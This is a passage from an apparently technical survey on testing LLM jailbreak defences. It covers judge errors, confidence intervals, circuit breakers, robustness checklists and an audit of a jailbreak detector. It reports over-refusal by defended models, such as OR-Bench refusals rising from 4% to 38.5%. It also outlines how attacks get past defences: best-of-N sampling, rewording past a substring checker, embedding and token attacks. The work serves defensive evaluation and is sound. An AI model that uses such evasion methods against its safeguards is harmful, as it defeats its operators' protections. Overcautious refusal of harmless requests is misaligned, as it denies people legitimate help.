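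For the same reason, we can't infer the success rate of a typical single output from Schwinn and Geisler's 100%. The right count depends on the threat model. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can generate 20 outputs and keep the best one, so any success should count. For a hosted service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests, the success rate over the first few attempts matters more.

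### Combining several attacks

Testers who run several attacks also have to decide how to combine them. The results below are invented.

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Failure | Success | Success |
| 2 | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| 3 | Failure | Success | Failure | Success |
| 4 | Failure | Success | Failure | Success |
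| 5 | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The three attacks have an average success rate of 33%, and the best of them reaches 40%. The per-request worst case, which scores each request by the attack that works best on it, is 80%.

Adding an attack that never succeeds lowers the average success rate across attacks, even though the defence hasn't changed. It doesn't affect the per-request rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds. In the original circuit-breaker paper, the average success rate on the protected Mistral was 9.8%, but PAIR alone reached 23.3%. If every attack used the same requests, the per-request rate was at least 23.3%.

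### How judges make mistakes

A judge can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of harmful outputs it flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. If α is the true success rate with one output per request, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the measured success rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

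False positives matter most for strong defences, because nearly all the outputs are harmless. If α is 2%, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 would report 6.8%. Repeated attempts make this worse. If each request is tried 20 times and every output is harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of outputs, independently each time, will flag at least one output for 18% of requests.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 outputs. HarmBench's judge flagged 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless outputs. Three small general-purpose models, each prompted to act as a judge, flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs. Gao didn't tune their prompts, and larger models may do better.

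Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. This works only if harmful outputs are about as common in the test as in the labelled set. With Gao's error rates and a true success rate of 5%, the rate measured with HarmBench's judge would be 20%, and multiplying by the judge's precision of 0.835 would give 17%.

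The false-positive rate also varies. In the original circuit-breaker test, the same judge scored manual jailbreaks against the protected Llama-3 as succeeding 0.0% of the time, which would be almost impossible if it wrongly flagged 16% of harmless outputs there. This is presumably because plain refusals are easy to recognise. To correct a measured rate, a tester therefore needs human labels for outputs from the same defence and attack.

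In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for outputs from attacks on four models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, four established judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge was right only 45% of the time on one combination of model and attack, compared with 90% in Gao's study.

Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of outputs. Gao used the set on which HarmBench's developers had validated their judge. The *Coin Flip* team labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. Their result therefore applies only to outputs that at least one judge flags as harmful, though these are the outputs that determine a success rate. According to the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful, or 22%, although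 the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

### Attacks that profit from the judge's errors

An attack that keeps the output the judge scores highest selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for harmful answers. Best-of-N does this by drawing many samples. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. An attack that trains or searches on the judge's score can exploit these mistakes more systematically, because optimising that score favours the kinds of text the judge overrates.

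Scoring the final outputs with a second judge helps if the two judges make different mistakes. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared HarmBench's judge with StrongREJECT on more than five million outputs and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so agreement between judges can't replace reading the outputs.

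Errors in the other direction can make a defence look better than it is. Gao placed a refusal sentence in front of harmful outputs and left the rest unchanged. The three general-purpose judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while HarmBench's judge reversed 0.4%. A judge could therefore record a refusal when a steering defence makes a model apologise and then answer anyway. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of outputs, without deliberately attacking the judge, could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

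Some disagreements about whether an attack succeeded come from different definitions of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) treats answers that people labelled "partially successful" as successes, whereas Anthropic's marking scheme required a minimum level of detail, so the same output could count as a success under only one of them. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes from tests on small models that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

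### Scoring output that breaks down

Circuit breakers add another difficulty because a model with rerouted activations often produces text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. The text may repeat words from the harmful request, which a judge could mistake for compliance. It may also contain several useful sentences before becoming incoherent, and a judge could reasonably give more weight to either part.

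When Hughes and colleagues tested Gray Swan AI's Cygnet, about 90% of the outputs that their judge marked as harmful contained a notice that the safeguard had cut the model off. They still counted many of these as successful attacks because harmful information came before the notice, and they accepted any information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. Cygnet would probably have scored better on the same outputs under a stricter marking scheme.

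Beyer and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that judges produce more false positives on circuit-breaker models than on others. If so, using only an automated judge to compare them with undefended models will make circuit breakers look less effective than they are. Hughes and colleagues discarded outputs that were under 50 words long or merely restated the request, along with some in which the model only tried to decode the altered text. They then read every output that the judge had flagged. They calculated their figure of 52% for the open circuit-breaker model after this review.

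General-purpose judges can misjudge outputs with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers as correct up to 35% of the time. GPT-4o was judging correctness rather than harm, so this is only indirect evidence about jailbreak judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that circuit breakers may make judging even less reliable, but it didn't test them.

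Schwinn and Geisler checked their own judge by hand and found one false positive in 20 outputs and three false negatives in another 20. Because the samples are so small, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.1% to 25% for the false positive rate and from 3% to 38% for the false negative rate. Their counting rule reduces the effect of false positives, since wrongly flagging one output changes a request's score only if none of its other 19 outputs is harmful. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs for each new attack or defence. Five errors in 100 would give a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%.

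### How much a small test can show

These intervals also apply to success rates. In tests of CounterSteer, which steers an agent away from hidden instructions, a search over wordings made the agent call a different tool in 3 of 18 samples. The measured rate is 17%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 41%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more successes in 18, and at the upper limit there would be the same chance of three or fewer.

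Eighteen samples are still enough to show a large difference. The same kind of search changed a value in a tool call in 13 of 18 samples (confidence interval 47% to 90%), so CounterSteer almost certainly protects the choice of tool better than it protects the values. Its lead over rival defences is less certain. A rival that failed on 17 of the 18 samples has an interval from 73% to nearly 100%, which overlaps with CounterSteer's 47% to 90%.

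A result of zero also needs an upper bound. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 requests is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so a defence that stopped all 20 attacks could still have a true rate of about 14%. A tester would need about 300 requests without a success to bring the bound down to 1%.

Beyer and colleagues note that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use fewer. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%, so two defences several points apart may not differ. *GuidedBench* (2025) found an average interval width of 6.2 points at 200 requests, but the width depends on the success rate. An exact 95% interval at 200 requests is about 14 points wide when the rate is 50% and about 7 when it is 5%.

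Generating more outputs doesn't make up for a shortage of requests. Twenty outputs for each of 20 requests give 400 verdicts, but outputs for the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester should treat the 20 requests as the sample. The requests must also be harmful, because a model that answers a harmless one hasn't failed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

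A confidence interval accounts for chance in the tester's choice of requests, but not for a weak attack. CounterSteer stopped all 2,052 replayed contest texts, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.15%. Because the test was static, that bound does not cover text designed to beat CounterSteer.

### Capability and false refusals

A defence that refuses every request can't be broken, but it is useless, as is a detector that flags everything. Testers therefore also measure how much a defence harms ordinary use, and different measures can give very different impressions of that harm.

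Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as "imposing almost no penalty on standard capability". The protected Mistral model lost just under 1% of its MT-Bench score. Thompson and Sklar of Confirm Labs reported in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that adding circuit breakers to Llama-3 raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4% to 38.5%.

The two findings concern different models, but both could be true of the same one. MT-Bench measures how well a model answers ordinary questions, most of which are unrelated to harmful topics. Thompson and Sklar used OR-Bench prompts, which the Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes as harmless but sensitive prompts that models tend to refuse. If such prompts hypothetically made up 2% of everyday use, a rise of 34.5 percentage points in their refusal rate would add only 0.7 points to the overall refusal rate. Most users would not notice the change,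 but someone with a medical or legal question that sounds suspicious might often get no answer.

Tests on everyday conversations fit this explanation. Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3's refusals on WildChat rose by only four percentage points. One of the Confirm Labs researchers later tried 200 WildChat prompts and found a similar rise, from 5.5% to 9%.

People disagree about how much the OR-Bench result matters. Beyer and colleagues consider some OR-Bench prompts ambiguous, such as one about writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt in order to understand the warning signs. A developer might prefer the model to refuse such requests. But the undefended Llama-3 refused only 4% of the prompts, so circuit breakers made it much more cautious. Some of the apparent robustness may come from that caution.

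Automated scoring can also understate how much a defence worsens a model's answers to harmless questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's version of OR-Bench counts refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases. If circuit breakers made a model answer a harmless question with nonsense, this method would count the nonsense as a helpful reply. A tester should count nonsense replies together with refusals.

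Beyer and colleagues recommend always evaluating robustness and false refusals together. The clearest way is to plot the attack success rate against the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or fails to answer sensibly. Changing the steering strength or a probe's threshold moves a defence along a curve on this plot, so a single point with fewer successful attacks and more false refusals could come from a better defence or from the same one at a stricter setting. A new defence shows an improvement only if its curve has a lower attack success rate at the same rate of false refusals, measured with the same requests and attacks.

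Random refusal gives a useful baseline. Suppose a system refuses a randomly chosen share r of the requests that the model would otherwise answer, and sticks to its choice when the user asks again. If A is the original attack success rate, the new rate is

A(1 − r)

Raising Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench from 4% to 38.5% this way would require an r of about 0.36. The average success rate in the original tests would then fall from 38.1% to about 24%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.8%, so against those attacks they did far better than random refusal with the same refusal rate on OR-Bench. Random refusal with that r would have done better against Schwinn and Geisler's strongest attack, which succeeded on every request despite circuit breakers.

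## Proposed standards and how to check that a test works

A test is unreliable if its attack is too weak to find the inputs that break a defence, however carefully the results are counted. Since 2019, researchers have published several lists of what a robustness test should include. Some have also devised ways to test the attack itself by giving it a problem that a competent attack must be able to solve.

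### The 2019 checklist

The most detailed list is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini and colleagues wrote mainly with image classifiers in mind. They included an item only if they knew of several flawed evaluations in which it would have exposed the mistake. Its main demands are:

- a precise threat model, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works
- attacks on the complete defence, from input to final output, with a loss adapted to it
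- a curve showing how the success rate rises with the size of the change allowed, continued until it reaches 100%
- evidence that the attack has converged, meaning that running it for longer wouldn't help
- at least one attack that uses no gradients, and one that sees only the final label
- the code and trained model used in the paper, with a single command that runs the whole defence on an input.

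The curve is useful because a single success rate doesn't show whether the attack was working. A working attack on a partly robust classifier might succeed on 20%, 45%, 80% and 100% of images as the limit doubles three times. Rates of 20%, 24%, 25% and 25% would suggest that the search is stuck, because a large enough limit lets the attacker replace the whole image. For an attack with no limit, Carlini and colleagues want the paper to report how large a change the attack needed instead of its success rate.

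To check convergence, the tester plots the attack's success rate against the number of steps, looks for a plateau, then doubles the steps to see whether the rate rises. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on changes to each pixel, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues note that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step count is hard to justify as part of a threat model.

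One proposed standard is to compare gradient-free and gradient attacks image by image. A gradient attack can have the higher average success rate and still miss images that the gradient-free attack breaks, and those images may show where its gradients fail. Gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomised defences in 2019, so they can miss weaknesses too.

In another group of checks, the tester weakens the defence on purpose. If a defence relies on randomness, the tester can fix the random draw and attack again, and an attack that still fails is probably faulty. The tester can also remove the protective parts, or set them too low to work, and confirm that the attack then succeeds. This is easy with steering, because the tester can repeat the attack while lowering the strength α towards zero. The adaptive test of JRS-Rem, the image defence that removes a jailbreak shift, would have benefited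 from such a check.

The demand for published code comes from the experience of Athalye and colleagues. They spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences as evaluating them, and one re-implementation was wrong. Published code would have saved them most of that work.

Carlini and colleagues warn repeatedly against treating the list as proof that a defence was tested properly, and its first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not. They also estimated that researchers published only one re-test for every ten papers proposing defences. Carlini and colleagues would still want other people to repeat the tests even if every developer followed their advice.

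### What language models add

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues proposed a first set of prerequisites for testing language models. They were worried that researchers would repeat the mistakes of the image work, partly because two papers could describe the same threat model and still differ in details that change the result. They ask each paper to specify:

- whether the model has a system prompt, and whether the defender optimised it against the attack
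- whether the attacker may only add text to a fixed request or may rewrite all of it
- whether the attacker can use images or audio as well as text
- whether the aim is a particular string, a particular harmful behaviour or any harmful output
- how many tokens the attacker may change
- whether the attack works on tokens or directly on embeddings.

They recommend leaving the attacker as free as possible, because a defence can overfit to a narrow threat model. To show this, they attacked a defence by Kumar and colleagues that came with a mathematical guarantee. In that defence, a second model checks every substring of the prompt for harmful requests before the main model answers. An attacker who can only add text to a harmful request can't hide it, because the original request is always one of the substrings. The guarantee is therefore as good as the checker's ability to recognise plain harmful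 requests.

Schwinn and colleagues changed one assumption by letting the attacker reword the request. They made the request vague enough that the checker flagged nothing, then ran an ordinary suffix search, and the model gave a harmful response. They present this as a single demonstration and report no success rate. The result doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof's threat model excludes rewording. But real attackers can reword their requests, so the guarantee covers much less than a reader might expect.

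In 2025, Nasr and colleagues drew four lessons from breaking 12 defences. As demands on a new paper, they are roughly these:

- Don't base a claim of robustness on a fixed set of attack prompts. Defences that report almost no successful attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.
- Run strong automated attacks, such as reinforcement learning or search, but treat surviving them as a minimum requirement and don't design the defence to beat them.
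- Have people attack the defence. Academic developers should try to break their own work by hand and make it easy for others to try. Companies should tell their human testers how the defence works.
- Don't rely on an automated judge alone.

Nasr and colleagues' own competition didn't follow this advice about informing testers. This doesn't weaken the result, because participants broke the defences anyway, but it would have mattered a great deal if they had failed.

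The two sets of proposals partly conflict. Schwinn and colleagues favoured simple shared benchmarks, at least while attacks were inefficient, because they make results comparable and leave less room for error. Nasr and colleagues blame small fixed datasets for much of the false confidence in current defences. A tester can satisfy both by using a shared set of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, and searching for new attack prompts for each defence.

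### Official guidance

Government guidance is more general. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step process for companies that develop leading models. A company should:

1. State what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind.
2. Describe the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
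5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down the justification.

These are recommendations, and the summary doesn't require adaptive attacks. It allows several types of evidence, including attempts by people to break the safeguards, automated robustness tests and static tests on existing datasets. A company could follow all five steps and rely largely on static results. The main protection against this is the institute's recommendation that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the company has gathered.

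The process covers some things that the research checklists largely leave out. It includes repeated testing after launch, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. It also counts measures that keep attackers from using the system at all. A follow-up from the AI Security Institute gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy is meant to provide a common language and to inform other standards and future practice guides, but it isn't a test that a defence can pass or fail.

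### Why passing the warning-sign test proves little

A defence can show none of the five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 and still not be truly robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Many developers nevertheless conclude that their defence's robustness is real if none of the signs appears.

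Popovic and colleagues examined Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much noise to use. Its developers had combined it with adversarial training and found none of the five signs. Popovic's team trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with and without the noise, then attacked both versions with ten steps of PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255.

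| Network and attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Without noise, PGD | 65.44% |
| With noise, PGD | 70.26% |
| With noise, PGD with averaged gradients | 62.70% |

The noise seemed to add almost five points of robustness under the ordinary attack, but when the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise. With a limit of 4/255, the apparent gain was nearly ten points, and averaging turned it into a loss of more than six.

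The defence probably avoided the warning signs because its gradients were noisy but not useless. An attacker whose gradients are right on average still benefits from more steps, and can still beat random guessing and reach 100% success when there is no limit. The five signs are good at detecting a search that has failed badly, but they can easily miss one that has only been weakened, which is enough to make a useless addition look like an improvement.

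Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but they acknowledge that the longer list could still miss other cases. A tester who sees any of the signs should look for a fault in the attack, but seeing none rules out only some of the more obvious faults.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

A more demanding check is to create a model that certainly has a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a check for image classifiers, called the binarization test, which is run for each test image.

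1. Draw random points well inside the permitted distance ε from the image, and others at exactly that distance.
2. Run all the points through the defended network and record the activations just before the last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to give the image and the inner points one label and the outer points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
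4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the image.

Each outer point is an adversarial example because it is within the limit and has a different label from the image. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds any adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything in it that disrupts the attack's gradients will usually disrupt them in the test too.

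The one-pixel classifier used earlier to explain shattered gradients can illustrate this test. The defence rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth, the pixel starts at 0.52, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.04. The new last layer gives one label when the rounded value is 0.5 and another when it is 0.6, and the planted example is 0.56. PGD stays at 0.52 and fails the test, while PGD with BPDA reaches 0.56 and passes.

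The test must also be too hard for random guessing to pass reliably. In the one-pixel example, 20 random guesses within the limit would find a value that rounds to 0.6 about 93% of the time. To check for this problem, Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search with about as many queries as the attack uses. They advise making the test as hard as possible at first, then easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random guessing does about as well at that setting, passing the test shows very little about the attack's strength.

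Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. One was for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, who had reported 60.15% accuracy under attack. Nobody had yet broken this defence. Every image in the test had an adversarial example, but the attack Sarkar and colleagues used found one for only 4% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a bug in the evaluation code. Some layers rescale activations using running statistics, and the code let those statistics change during the attack, so the network kept changing. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found adversarial examples for 100% of the images in the test, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 1% or less.

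Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples, so the attack must change the label without raising an alarm. But if the detector rarely raises an alarm on the modified problem, an attack that ignores the detector could pass by luck. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both versions.

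Yang and colleagues tested a detector that reads a classifier's activations, using an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also matched the activations of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99, and the defence's accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this error because its modified classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

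Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken their target defences. A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, whatever the attack's test score. The score matters when a developer wants to treat an attack's failure as evidence that the defence is robust.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test for networks with a simple last layer and expect developers of other defences to create their own versions. For circuit breakers, a tester could fine-tune a copy of the protected model to comply whenever a certain vector appears in the input, then run the embedding attack on that copy. A planted phrase would be a less reliable check on text attacks. Even a good search might never find an arbitrary phrase among so many possible strings, so failing to find it would be weak evidence about how well the search handles ordinary weaknesses.

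### Auditing a test of a jailbreak detector

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tested a detector with an embedding attack that failed completely. The detector is a small state-space model, a network that reads tokens in order and updates an internal state after each one. It reads the prompt's embeddings from the lookup table of Mamba-130M, a small language model, before any of that model's layers run. It then averages its outputs over the prompt, computes a score, and flags the prompt if the score is above zero.

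In the embedding test, the attacker had the detector's gradients and tried over 100 steps to lower the scores of 20 plainly harmful requests. The total change across all of a prompt's embeddings was limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The average score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt's score fell below zero.

Thapliyal attributes the failure partly to the margin of about 3.7 being far larger than the limit of 0.5. But these numbers can't be compared directly, because the margin is a difference in score and the limit is a distance between embeddings. The relevant quantity is how quickly the score changes with distance, which a test at a single limit can't show.

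The limit is also very tight. Each embedding contains 768 numbers, so a prompt of 15 tokens has 11,520. Spread evenly, a total distance of 0.5 lets each number change by

0.5 / √11,520 ≈ 0.005

The first step of the optimiser, Adam, changes each number by about the step size, which was 0.01. That would move the whole prompt a distance of about 1.07, so the attack should have reached its limit on the first step. The other 99 steps could then only move the prompt within the same small region. By comparison, one of the paper's illustrations of the area around a prompt lets each number change by up to 0.8, and changing a single number by that much would exceed the attack's limit.

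The table compares the embedding test with the main demands.

| Demand | Embedding test |
|---|---|
| Stated threat model | Met in part: gives the access and limit, but no reason for choosing 0.5 |
| Loss aimed at the defence | Met: lowers the detector's own score |
| Success at increasing limits, up to 100% | Missed: one limit, no successes |
| Proof of convergence | Met in part: plots the score over 100 steps, but has no longer run |
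| Check that the attack can succeed | Missed |
| Comparison with a gradient-free attack | Met, and the gradient-free attack on tokens did far better |
| Harmful output required for success | Missed: looks only at the detector's score |
| Enough requests | Missed: zero successes in 20 leaves a true rate of up to about 14% |

When Thapliyal let the attacker change real tokens, a black-box attack got 28 of 30 direct requests (93.3%) past the detector, and a white-box attack got all 30 past. Neither attack succeeded on requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The paper therefore calls the detector vulnerable and describes the embedding attack as only a proxy for white-box robustness.

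Replacing a token changes the embeddings, so the successful token attacks show that embedding changes can also get past the detector if the limit on their size is large enough. The embedding attack failed to find such changes because its limit was too small, because it searched badly, or both. The following experiment would separate these explanations.

1. For each request that the token attack got past the detector, measure the distance d between the original embeddings and those of the altered prompt.
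2. Run the embedding attack with d as its limit. The altered prompt is a known solution, so this works like the binarization test without any retraining. If the attack fails here, it needs repair.
3. Once it passes, run it on all 100 harmful requests in the benchmark, raising the limit from 0.5 until every request gets past the detector. At each limit, try several starting points and double the number of steps.
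4. Generate answers from the altered inputs and count only those that a checked judge considers harmful. Mamba-130M is small and has no safety training, so this step would need a version of the detector built for a more capable model.
5. Repeat the test at a threshold that an operator could use.

With a threshold of zero, the detector flagged 55.7% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Raising the threshold to 2.46 cut this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of the static attacks. But the higher threshold would also reduce the average margin on the 20 requests from about 3.7 to 1.2, so an attacker would not have to lower the score nearly as much to avoid detection.

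The paper's title refers to a mathematical guarantee, which would make it unnecessary to test small changes with an attack. Thapliyal proves it only for a much simpler linear classifier of toxic comments, not for the jailbreak detector. The guarantee certified 59% of the classifier's test examples against changes of up to 0.0001 in each number, compared with 41% for a version trained without the relevant constraint. An average typing error causes a larger change than that.

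Thapliyal also states that a simple probe can't offer such a guarantee, but this is wrong for the linear probe used as a comparison. That probe averages the embeddings and computes w·h + b, where h is the average. If no number in any embedding changes by more than δ, the score can't change by more than

δ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₆₈|)

For example, if the absolute values of the weights add up to 50, a δ of 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.5, so any prompt with a larger margin is still classified the same way. The linear probe also separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the state-space detector on all three benchmarks. Neither guarantee would be of much use against attacks that replace whole tokens, which usually change the embeddings by far more.

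### Demands that fit language models poorly

Plotting the 2019 curve requires a measure of how much the attacker has changed the input, and there is no agreed measure for text. A tester can plot success against the number of attempts, the number of tokens changed, the computing time or the distance between embeddings. These measures can rank defences differently. One defence might resist short suffixes but fail against a complete rewrite, while another might hold for ten attempts but fail after a thousand. The number of attempts is probably the most useful measure for a hosted service because the operator can limit it.

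The curve also need not reach 100%, because a language model may lack the knowledge to answer some harmful requests. If the curve levels off at 60%, the attack may be failing on the remaining requests, or the model may not know how to answer them. To tell these apart, the tester can run the same requests on an undefended copy of the model, or on one fine-tuned to comply.

It is difficult to prove that an attack has converged because the check takes so many queries. At Nasr and colleagues' figure of 256,000 queries for one GCG suffix, doubling the steps on 100 requests would take 51.2 million queries. Carlini and colleagues ask for the convergence check on at least a few inputs, which is more manageable. A tester could also extend only the attacks that failed, since the others have already produced harmful output.

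It is harder to set a standard for human testing. Nasr and colleagues report that expert testers still routinely find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. But human testing is expensive, testers differ in skill, and nobody can rerun the same test exactly. None of the proposals specifies how many people or hours would be enough. Researchers can at least report how long the testers worked, what they knew about the defence, what feedback they received and how much they could earn.

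Academics who build a defence on an open model can realistically release the code and weights, but a company that sells access to its model is unlikely to publish either. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that companies need not share all of them with everyone involved. Outside testers can still do useful work without every detail. But if they can't see the detector or steering rule, they can't run the white-box checks, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that the defence works.
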